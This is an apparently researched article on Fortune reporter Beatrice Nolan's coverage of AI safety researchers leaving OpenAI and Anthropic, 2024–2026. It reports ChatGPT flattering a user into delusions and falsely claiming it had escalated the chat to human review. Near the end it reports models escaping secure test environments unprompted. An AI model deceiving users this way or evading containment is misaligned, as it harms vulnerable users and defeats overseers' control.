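# Beatrice Nolan's reporting on safety researchers leaving OpenAI and other AI labs

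## Beatrice Nolan and the OpenAI departures of 2024

Beatrice Nolan is a senior AI reporter in the London office of Fortune, the American business magazine. Some of her reporting is about people who worked on AI safety at a leading AI company, then left and publicly explained why. The companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff.

Nolan came to the subject from general technology reporting. Roush (2025) reported in *Fortune hires Nolan to cover tech in London* that she joined Business Insider in January 2022 as a fellow on its careers desk and later covered technology and the future of work there, with a focus on AI. Fortune hired her in January 2025. Its *Beatrice Nolan* author page now lists her as a co-writer of the Eye on AI newsletter and co-host of a weekly video podcast with Jeremy Kahn, the magazine's AI editor.

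Nolan's articles refer to a group of departures from OpenAI in 2024, before she joined Fortune. Her colleagues Christiaan Hetzner, Sharon Goldman and Kahn wrote Fortune's main stories on those exits.

A few terms recur in all of this coverage. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals and values its developers intend. *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can do cognitive tasks about as well as a person, or better. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) summarises OpenAI's own definition as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than any human, and in some definitions than all humans together. *Compute* is the computing power used to train, run and study AI models. It comes from specialised chips, and a chip running a safety experiment cannot train the next product at the same time.

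### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of the company and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of working out within four years how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent.

OpenAI aligned its models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones, and Sutskever and Leike expected people to lose that ability with systems much smarter than themselves. So they proposed to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as able as a human one, and use it to do alignment research at great scale. To make sure they could trust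 it, they planned to use AI to help evaluate work too difficult for people to check, and to automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods caught them.

Such a plan needs many chips, and OpenAI promised “20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years”. This meant 20% of what it had secured by July 2023, not of anything it might secure later. OpenAI pledged the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, on which it expected “many teams” to work, and set no yearly schedule.

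### Altman's removal

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board's stated reason was that Altman “was not consistently candid” with it, Robison (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the removal and told Altman about it. Staff rebelled, investors pressed for a reversal, and Altman was back within days. Sutskever wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the firing, and he lost his board seat. According to Fortune (2024), people with tech and business backgrounds replaced the mostly technical and academic members who had ousted Altman.

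How much safety concerns contributed to Altman's firing is less clear than later retellings suggest. The board's stated reason was about candour and did not mention AI safety. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, described the cause as concerns about Altman's leadership and communication with the board, “particularly regarding AI safety”.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited people familiar with the Superalignment team who said Sutskever never came back to work after Altman's return. They denied other reports that he was still co-leading the team remotely, and said he no longer had access to its work.

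### The resignations of May 2024

Sutskever announced on Tuesday 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI. Metz (2024) reported it for Bloomberg that evening in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, which Fortune ran. Within hours, Leike posted “I resigned” on X.

The next morning Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, connected the two exits with earlier ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left in April, and William Saunders before him. Leopold Aschenbrenner had also left, reportedly fired for leaking information. Hetzner asked whether the company's safety team was gradually hollowing out. But he also reported that Sutskever's farewell was warm. Sutskever called the company's trajectory “nothing short of miraculous”, said he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely, and endorsed Altman and the other leaders by name. Hetzner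 took this to suggest that safety was not Sutskever's reason for leaving. Altman was just as warm. Business Insider's *Sam Altman gracefully thanked his OpenAI cofounder who quit* (2024) quotes him calling Sutskever “a guiding light of our field”.

Leike explained his departure three days later, on Friday 17 May, in a thread on X. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported it the same day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for a long time, until they reached a breaking point, and that “safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products”. (Safety culture is how seriously an organisation treats risk in its everyday decisions, as distinct from its written policies.) According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders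 exit*, he also wanted the company to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society. He said his team had been “sailing against the wind” for some months and was sometimes “struggling for compute”.

Bloomberg reported that day that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team. The company reassigned the team's remaining staff, about 25 people by Kahn's count, to other groups. Kahn also wrote, incorrectly, that Leike resigned on the Friday, two days after Sutskever. Both men had announced their exits on the Tuesday, and the criticism came on the Friday.

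Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, also resigned on 14 May, though the public learned of it only on 22 May. She wrote on X that she had quit a few hours before hearing the news about Sutskever and Leike, and had decided independently of them. Business Insider's *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024) covers her reasons. She said she shared the two men's concerns and had others of her own. She wanted better decision-making, accountability, transparency and enforcement of policy, and more care over the technology's effects on inequality, rights and the environment. She also warned that tech companies can weaken their critics by dividing them. The headline's phrase “safety concerns” covers only part of this, and her wider list makes it harder to treat the departures as the quarrel of one research team preoccupied with superintelligence.

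Nolan was working at Business Insider that month. Neither story has a byline on the outlet's Indian site, so there is no basis for crediting either to her.

### What happened to the 20%

Leike had said that his team was short of compute, and Kahn investigated how short. For his exclusive of 21 May 2024, six anonymous people who knew the team's work told him that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team had an ordinary allocation, which the company reviewed every quarter. OpenAI's researchers could also request extra chips between reviews, known as "flex" compute, but leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests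 for comment. The team did publish some work, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

The six disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it worsened after the board crisis, which fits Leike's own "past few months". If they are right, the team lost its share of chips when it lost Sutskever's support; sources also told Kahn that he had been the only member of the team with enough political capital to win arguments over chips. The sixth said the team had been short from the very beginning, which would mean that OpenAI had never followed the pledge when dividing up its chips, even while Sutskever, one of its most senior people, was there to defend it.

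It is unclear whether OpenAI broke its pledge, because nobody had defined the terms. One source told Kahn that the team never learned how the company meant to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that the team had received only around 1% to 2%, and on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. This supports Kahn's finding, though the two publications may have spoken to some of the same people. The figure is also consistent with a plan to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, but OpenAI closed the team ten months into the four years, before any large final instalment could reach it. The company might still have used the compute on the same problem elsewhere, as its 2023 wording allowed, but it gave Kahn no figures to show that it had.

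Kahn's sources withheld their names because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. They had reason to worry, because a clause in OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back the vested equity of former staff who publicly criticised it or even acknowledged that the clause existed. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman said that he had not known about the clause and was “genuinely embarrassed”, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Until then, former employees' silence was poor evidence that they had left OpenAI content.

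### OpenAI's replies

In his first reply to Leike, Altman wrote that Leike was right, that “we have a lot more to do”, and that a longer post would follow, according to the Milwaukee Independent.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, co-wrote that post, which appeared on Saturday 18 May. The two wrote that making a new technology safe for the first time is not easy, and that safety work had to rise to match the stakes of each new model. In response to the charge of haste, they said they did not yet know when they would reach their safety bar for releases, and that it was fine if this delayed a launch. They did not address the complaint about compute in the passages that Axios and Kahn quoted.

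Kahn read the note as a choice to do much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on controlling future ones. This is close to what the industry calls iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems step by step and adjusting safety measures to what their use reveals. Axios traced the idea to an earlier decision by Altman and OpenAI that the best way to a safe future was to put AI into many people's hands and so expose its flaws quickly. OpenAI had a real disagreement over method as well as a public relations problem. Sutskever and Leike had also meant to run experiments on existing models, but they had argued that the methods that work on those models would fail on much smarter ones. If so, a good record with each release is weak evidence about the system that matters most. Axios thought the exits were at least as likely to be the “last gasp of dissent”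 over OpenAI's strategy of speed as a sign of a wider split.

On 21 May, the day of Kahn's exclusive, OpenAI (2024) published ten safety practices to coincide with an international AI summit in Seoul. It promised not to release any model that crossed the “Medium” threshold in its risk framework until safeguards had brought the score back down. It also accepted that it would need more time for safety testing before major launches, which partly addressed its critics' concerns. The document does not mention the Superalignment team or the 20%.

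OpenAI announced a new Safety and Security Committee a week later. In *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, Morris (2024) described it as a new team with the same charge as the one Altman had dismantled, and remarked that Altman's leading role in it might draw scrutiny. The remark about scrutiny is fair, since the other members Morris named, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, were all directors of the company. But Morris was wrong about the charge. The committee was to review OpenAI's processes for 90 days and make recommendations to the full board, while the Superalignment team had been a research group working on an unsolved technical problem, with experiments that a committee of directors could not take over.

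### Kokotajlo's count

Goldman returned to the subject on 26 August 2024 with an interview in which Kokotajlo said that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left.

This is one former employee's estimate, given four months after he left the company, and Goldman had no headcount from OpenAI to compare it with. She did name ten people who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and the cofounder John Schulman, so a loss of about fourteen is believable. It is harder to judge from this how much safety work was still going on. Kokotajlo himself said that some of the remaining Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, and Goldman added that other employees worked on the safety of current models.

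He said he could not speak for everyone who had left, but he saw the departures as uncoordinated, with “people sort of individually giving up”. He guessed that many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He described a “chilling effect” on staff who tried to publish research about AGI's risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. His doubts predated the board crisis, but the removal of three safety-minded directors had “sealed the deal”. He also gave a version of what critics of the industry call the race argument, that competition pushes every lab to move faster than is safe. He said employees' incentives lead them to conclude that humanity is better off if their own company reaches AGI first.

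Goldman included the views of people who thought the worry was exaggerated. The prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun held that AGI was decades away and that AI could help with real threats such as climate change and pandemics. Critics also feared laws that would stifle innovation, and pointed to money from organisations with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the ways of giving that help others most, and which came to treat AI risk as a priority. These arguments concern whether the departure of fourteen people mattered, not whether it happened.

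OpenAI did not respond before publication. The next day Goldman added a spokesperson's statement that the company was proud of its record of “providing the most capable and safest AI systems”, believed in its scientific approach to risk and considered rigorous debate crucial. The spokesperson did not dispute Kokotajlo's figure or offer another in the words Goldman quoted.

Fortune (2024) covered the exit of the policy researcher Miles Brundage on 24 October. By then, Leike and Schulman were at Anthropic and Sutskever had started Safe Superintelligence. Fortune wrote that Sutskever had left to concentrate on safe AI, a motive he had not given in May. Nolan joined the magazine less than three months later. When she retold Leike's departure in June 2025, she included his line about shiny products, dated the exit loosely to "early 2024", and left out the dispute over compute.

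## Steven Adler and Miles Brundage on OpenAI, 2025

Steven Adler announced on 27 January 2025 that he had left OpenAI late in 2024, after four years at the company. Nolan (2025) reported it the next morning in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, one of the two oldest pieces on Fortune's list of her work.

According to his LinkedIn profile, Adler had led safety research and programmes for product launches and for more speculative long-term systems. On X he called his time at OpenAI “a wild ride with lots of chapters” and said he would miss many parts of it, but that he was “pretty terrified by the pace of AI development”. When he thought about where to raise a family or how much to save for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would last that long.

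### Adler's race argument

Adler said that no lab has a solution to alignment today, and that the faster the labs race towards AGI, the less likely anyone is to find one in time. A lab that wants to be careful cannot fix this alone, because if it slows down, rivals can cut corners to catch up, “maybe disastrously”. Every lab knows this, so they all speed up, including any that would rather not. Adler called the result “a really bad equilibrium”. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing course alone, so if he is right, one company's restraint achieves little and the rules have to bind everyone. He hoped the labs would be candid about the “real safety regs” needed to stop the race.

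In May 2024, Jan Leike had blamed the priorities of OpenAI's leaders, whereas Adler described a pressure that would push even a well-led lab the same way. The most disputable part of Adler's argument is its assumption that speed makes a solution less likely. OpenAI holds that labs learn to make AI safe by building and releasing it. If so, some of the work that speeds up the race also helps with safety, a possibility Adler doesn't address in the remarks Nolan quoted.

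Nolan reported Adler's posts alongside the news about DeepSeek, which had potentially matched or beaten the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Investors were alarmed on the day of Adler's announcement. Sam Altman said it was “invigorating to have a new competitor” and that OpenAI would bring forward some releases. This is the article's best evidence for Adler's view, since a leading lab was openly responding to a rival by moving faster. But an earlier release does not necessarily mean less safety testing, and Nolan did not report that OpenAI had cut any. Adler had also left weeks before the alarm over DeepSeek, so it cannot have prompted his exit.

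She then quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had told the Financial Times that the AGI race was “a race towards the edge of a cliff”. Russell said that even the chief executives in the race had acknowledged a significant probability that the winner would cause human extinction, because nobody knows how to control systems more intelligent than people. In the quotation, he supports Adler's premise about alignment but does not criticise OpenAI in particular.

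The last part of the article is about OpenAI, described in a subheading as having “suffered an exodus of safety researchers”. Nolan recalled Altman's brief removal, the departures of Leike and Ilya Sutskever, and Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff working on long-term risks had left. Adler's departure belongs on that list, but in the posts Nolan quoted, he did not say that he had left over a dispute or that OpenAI was worse than its rivals. Readers could easily have mistaken his warning about the whole industry for another protest against OpenAI.

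### Brundage leaves OpenAI

Miles Brundage's quarrel with OpenAI was more specific, and it became public only after he left. He joined as a research scientist in 2018, ran policy research for several years, and finally led the AGI Readiness team, which worked on how the company and society should prepare for AGI. On 23 October 2024, he announced that he was leaving that Friday and that OpenAI was disbanding the team and moving its staff elsewhere in the company. Meyer (2024) covered his resignation in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*.

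Brundage said he left OpenAI mainly because its limits on what he could publish had become too tight and because he thought people would take warnings about AI more seriously from someone outside the industry. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He also wrote that labs have more reason to cut corners because they struggle to make believable promises about safety or to check one another's, a point that strengthens Adler's argument.

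Brundage left on friendly terms. Altman had commented on drafts of his farewell post, and Brundage still encouraged people to work at OpenAI if they took their influence on its culture seriously. The company offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models, but he had not decided whether to accept because the help might compromise his independence or appear to. A spokesperson said OpenAI was excited to learn from his work. Meyer suggested another possible motive for his departure. OpenAI had brought in senior policy staff over the years and narrowed Brundage's job, and Meyer guessed that losing his economics group to a new chief economist may have finally prompted him to leave. Brundage had not responded to Meyer's request for comment.

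### OpenAI's account of GPT-2

In the first week of March 2025, OpenAI published a statement of its safety principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*. OpenAI says it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to one that changes the world. On that view, a lab can learn little from today's weak systems except by rehearsing for the jump, so it treats them with more caution than they seem to deserve. OpenAI now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, so a lab can learn from each one how to handle the next. On this basis, the company argues for iterative deployment, or releasing systems step by step, and writes that “deployment aids rather than opposes safety”.

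The post's example of the old approach is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and an early predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. It could write a few coherent paragraphs before its output stopped making sense. OpenAI held back the full version for fear of misuse, and critics accused it of exaggerating the danger to get publicity.

Brundage, who had helped decide how to release GPT-2, objected on X on Wednesday 5 March to the document's account of that release. He praised most of the document, but said that the GPT-2 release “was 100% consistent” with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He also denied that a belief in sudden AGI had played any part in the decision. Wiggers (2025) reported his posts for TechCrunch on 6 March in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company*, and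 Nolan (2025) covered them on 7 March in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*.

OpenAI's own records from 2019 let readers check this. The sizes below are in parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

| Date in 2019 | Version of GPT-2 released | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
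| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | 100% |

The first release came on the day of the announcement. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that the company would withhold the trained model and release a much smaller one instead, as “an experiment in responsible disclosure”. OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019), a follow-up six months later, lists the next two model sizes. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates the last release to 5 November, just under nine months after the announcement.

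The steps also depended on what the company learned, which is the point of iterative deployment. In August OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that partners' findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. Its partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the one before it, so the last step added little credibility. OpenAI published these results with the full model. It noted that others had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its “original staged release plan” to give the field a complete test case.

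Brundage was largely right about the history, since the principle of releasing a little, learning and then releasing more was in place by May 2019. But “100%” is a little strong. February's “experiment” was not yet a promise to release the full model. People who downloaded GPT-2 could also keep it, so OpenAI could limit the risk only by starting with weak versions. From June 2020, it gave outside developers access to newer models through its own servers, where it could watch for misuse and cut people off.

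The evidence on motive also favours Brundage. In 2019 OpenAI said it feared people would misuse the model, a risk that does not depend on AGI arriving suddenly. In August it wrote that the problems of large models would “grow, rather than diminish, over time”, which sounds like a gradual view of progress. Brundage was, however, defending his own work. He co-wrote OpenAI's report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, which explains that staging allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Some colleagues may have had sudden AGI in mind, but the 2025 post offers no evidence of it.

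OpenAI seems to have softened the passage soon after Brundage complained. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a version in which the company had treated its systems with caution “disproportionate to their apparent power” and “didn't release” GPT-2. Brundage also quoted the word “disproportionate”. The post now describes “outsized caution” and says that OpenAI “initially” didn't release the model. The word “initially” implies that a release followed, which was part of Brundage's point. Neither Wiggers nor Nolan mentioned a revision.

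Nolan and Wiggers also left out the best evidence for Brundage's position, which is that anyone could download a small version of GPT-2 on the first day and a larger one in May. Nolan wrote that OpenAI gave selected news outlets a demo and eventually released a partial version, and Wiggers dated the partial version to six months after the announcement. Nolan also attributed the old belief in sudden AGI to OpenAI's safety researchers and policy staff. The post says "we", meaning the company, so her paraphrase makes the post look more like an attack on the safety staff than it was.

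### The burden of proof

Brundage cared about the GPT-2 story because of what it might be used to justify later. He thought the passage set up a burden of proof in which “concerns are alarmist” and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger justifies stopping; “otherwise, just keep shipping”. He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

Any lab needs a default for when the evidence is unclear. It can release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, or hold it back until someone shows that it is reasonably safe. If most of the evidence comes from releasing models, the first default nearly always favours the next release, because the danger can be shown only afterwards. That may be tolerable while mistakes are small and reversible, but it is a bad rule for a system whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

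GPT-2 turned out to be harmless enough, and Wiggers quoted Brundage's concession that “ex post, it prob. would have been OK” to release the model at once. Brundage still thought that doing so would have been irresponsible, given what people knew in early 2019. Nolan left this out, although it shows that the disagreement is about whether to judge a precaution by its outcome or by what was known at the time. Jack Clark, who was also a researcher at OpenAI then and later joined Anthropic, looked back in similar terms. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes his comparison with financial markets, where an investor can be right about what will happen and still be badly wrong about when. Willison noted that by 2024, training a GPT-2-class model from scratch cost about $20.

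Brundage limited his charge to the GPT-2 section, and his reading is less convincing for the post as a whole. OpenAI also writes that “the best time to act is before risks fully materialize”, and that lessons from earlier models are “useful but not definitive” for later ones. It accepts that a model's risks could one day outweigh its benefits, though even then its stated aim is to reduce the risks until people can have the benefits. OpenAI leans towards release in the post, but it does not require overwhelming evidence of danger before acting.

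Nolan asked three outsiders about the post. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thought OpenAI was moving away from theory, as if to say it would not rely on “math proving that the system is safe”, and he found it strange to give up a useful tool. OpenAI's wording was milder, since it wrote of learning from deployment “rather than just theoretical principles”. Trager also raised the best objection in the article, which is that some of OpenAI's systems might differ greatly from anything it had released before. Iterative deployment works well when a company releases models often and changes little each time, but after a large change, experience with the previous model would be a poor guide to the next. Trager also suspected the company of preparing justifications for future actions that might not meet its past standards.

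Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, warned that gradual rollouts could expose the public to harmful capabilities before OpenAI had dealt with them. He called the approach “reckless experimenting on the public” and saw it as part of a wider effort by the company to minimise government oversight. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of OpenAI, dismissed the post as marketing and “an excuse to dump stuff in the real world” without first testing it properly in isolation.

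In the post, OpenAI promises to test models in “secure, controlled settings” and to limit releases of riskier models to trusted users. Marcus may doubt that OpenAI would keep those promises, but it did not propose what he described. Nolan correctly remarked that the post never mentions “staged deployment”, but it includes part of the idea. She also presented iterative deployment as a new idea, although OpenAI had been writing about the safety lessons of deployment since around 2022. All three of her commentators were critical. Mowshowitz disagreed with several of the post's central assumptions but thought it mostly very good.

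### Two retellings of the Superalignment story

Both articles end by returning to May 2024, but describe it differently. In January, Nolan quoted Leike on “shiny products” and on his long disagreement with OpenAI's leadership. She added that Sutskever had not publicly criticised the company's approach to safety. She did not mention that OpenAI had closed their team, or that the team had been short of compute.

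The March article includes both the shortage of chips and Leike's "shiny products" complaint. That makes it more useful on safety culture, because the shortage is evidence of what the company did rather than one man's opinion. But Nolan described the broken commitment as 20% of OpenAI's computing power, which overstates a pledge that covered only what the company had secured by July 2023. She also dropped the caveat about Sutskever. Because she put Leike's complaint next to the news that both men had left at the same time, readers could assume that Sutskever had made it too. In both articles, Nolan attributed the estimate to Kokotajlo by name but left out OpenAI's response to it.

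Nolan's March article is better sourced than her January one. The January article is based on Adler's posts, his LinkedIn profile, a quote from Russell taken from another newspaper, and Fortune's earlier reporting. Nolan asked Adler for more detail outside normal working hours and published before he had replied. The article mentions no request to OpenAI for comment. For the March article, she got new comments from three people. Brundage declined to add to his posts, and OpenAI did not respond.

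### Later in 2025

Six weeks after Brundage's warning, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests models for catastrophic risks. Nolan's colleagues Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It would rely instead on its terms of service and on monitoring, which moves the check to after release, as Brundage had feared. An anonymous independent safety researcher found this reasonable because persuasion is hard to measure in advance. The framework also said that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, “we may adjust our requirements”. OpenAI's policy thus allowed for the competitive pressure described in Adler's race argument. Adler criticised a different change, the end of required safety tests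 for fine-tuned models (ones given extra training for a particular purpose), and accused OpenAI of “quietly reducing its safety commitments”. He was still “overall happy” to see the update.

That April he also joined eleven other former employees in a court filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of the twelve told Fortune (2025) that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, so self-interest is unlikely to explain why he took part.

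In June, Nolan wrote about former insiders again in an article on the “OpenAI Files”, a dossier from two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project. Nolan acknowledged that much of it had appeared before. She added reporting by the journalist Karen Hao that fills a gap in the January article. According to Hao, Sutskever had said privately that he did not think Altman should have “the finger on the button for AGI”, and Mira Murati had told staff in 2023 that she was not comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI. Hao also reported that Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020, had described Altman's tactics as “gaslighting” and “psychological abuse”. These are second-hand accounts of private remarks, and most concern Altman's character more than any safety decision. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan.

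Some people were leaving for other reasons. Fortune's list of Nolan's June articles includes one on engineers moving from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to Anthropic, and another on Meta offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A count of departures is therefore weak evidence about safety culture unless the people leaving give their reasons.

In July, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's rival Anthropic, had called xAI's failure to publish a safety report “reckless”. Musk's company had signed international commitments in 2024 to be open about its risk assessments. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. The episode resembles the corner-cutting that Adler had predicted, though it shows only that xAI did not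 publish a report.

In October, Adler gave Nolan an exclusive interview about a ChatGPT failure he had studied. Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman with no history of mental illness, had spent some 300 hours in a conversation of more than a million words with the chatbot. Its replies persuaded him that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. He broke free of these beliefs after about three weeks. Adler read the whole exchange, and Nolan (2025) reported his findings in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*.

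After Brooks realised what was happening, ChatGPT repeatedly produced messages saying that it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI, which it could not do. The messages were so insistent that Adler, who had spent four years at the company, contacted OpenAI to check. Brooks had also written to the support team about the psychological harm and received largely generic answers, including advice on personalisation settings. Adler said OpenAI had classifiers (automated filters) that could detect that ChatGPT was over-validating Brooks, but that the signal was “disconnected from the rest of the safety loop”. Nolan did not establish whether OpenAI was running them on live conversations at the time.

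This is better evidence about safety culture than Adler's posts in January, because it concerns tools and staff the company already had. Adler did not think the problem was intrinsic to AI. He recommended staffing support teams properly, making better use of existing safety tools, and prompting users to start a new chat when one runs long. This time OpenAI replied, and a spokesperson told Nolan that the conversation was with an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress with help from mental health experts. The statement did not cover the classifiers or the support team's replies to Brooks.

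## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, announced on X in September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of “racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives”. Nolan (2026) reported his resignation on 9 September in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

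Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, not on a safety team. For three years, his job had been to make models more capable. *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in the Straits Times, says he had considered Anthropic more cautious than OpenAI. People who left OpenAI unhappy in 2024 could go to Anthropic, as Jan Leike did. Coxon had already moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he was leaving the industry altogether.

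Reporters disagreed about the date of his post, which Nolan gave as Monday. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, an Associated Press story that Fortune also ran, gave Tuesday. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave Wednesday 9 September. X's ID number for each post encodes the time of posting, and Coxon's corresponds to 00:04 GMT on 9 September, when it was still Tuesday evening in New York and San Francisco. Monday is therefore wrong, and the other two dates are both correct because of the time difference.

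### Coxon's charges against the two companies

Coxon wrote that staff at OpenAI “have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes”, while staff at Anthropic understand the risks but are “locked in a race to get there first”. As Nolan paraphrased it, Anthropic's staff believe that no rival will act as responsibly as they will, and that they therefore have the best chance of working out how to build extremely powerful AI safely.

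Outsiders can't easily test the charge against OpenAI, and its leaders were at least talking about the stakes. On Sunday 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable ones with little human involvement. According to Nolan, he called a race towards it risky and favoured both a voluntary slowdown and binding rules for all the companies. But she also reported that on 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Coxon may have had this sort of gap between words and actions in mind when he used the word “internalized”.

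His charge against Anthropic is a version of the race argument Steven Adler made after leaving OpenAI, that careful labs speed up because they cannot stop the others. In Coxon's version, Anthropic speeds up because it believes it is the careful lab. That belief might be true, but it gives Anthropic no point at which to stop, since there will nearly always be a rival it trusts less. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there sometimes seemed to be “excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China”, which could help justify pushing ahead.

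An Anthropic researcher could reply that if the staff are right about their rivals, every careful person who quits leaves the technology to less careful people. Nolan wrote that Coxon called for other employees to follow his lead, but in the passage she quoted, he asks them whether to put their heads down or “call for different conditions”, which they can do without resigning. Stanciuc reported that Coxon also thought private companies should not decide alone to build such systems.

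In the same interview with Axios, published on the day of Nolan's article, Coxon said that he had been at Anthropic for just four months and had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about the future because, he said, a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or “skip steps in the oversight process”. His accusation against Anthropic is therefore mostly a prediction. He was better placed to judge OpenAI's staff, having spent far longer there. Fortune's headline on the Associated Press story greatly overstated his time at Anthropic by referring to “3 years of working at the lab”.

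### Support from current employees

Nolan treated this resignation as different from earlier ones because two Anthropic employees had publicly confirmed some of what Coxon said. In 2024, the people who described OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team stayed anonymous for fear of losing their jobs or shares.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied less than 90 minutes after Coxon's post. “Jacob is correct here”, he wrote, adding that “we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!” He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

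Nolan left out the part of Hubinger's post where he says he believes Anthropic “is trying its best”, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger, but apparently not that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly. Nolan accurately wrote that the two employees confirmed “some of Coxon’s assertions”, but her readers could not tell that Hubinger had also defended the company.

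The other employee was Samuel Marks, who had criticised xAI's missing safety report in 2025 and now led Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team. He stressed that he was posting in a personal capacity, not on behalf of the company. Nolan reported these points from his thread:

- AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and “the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are”.
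- Companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of “less responsible” competitors.
- Researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only “methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior”.
- Models from more than one developer had recently broken out of secure test environments, though nobody had asked them to.

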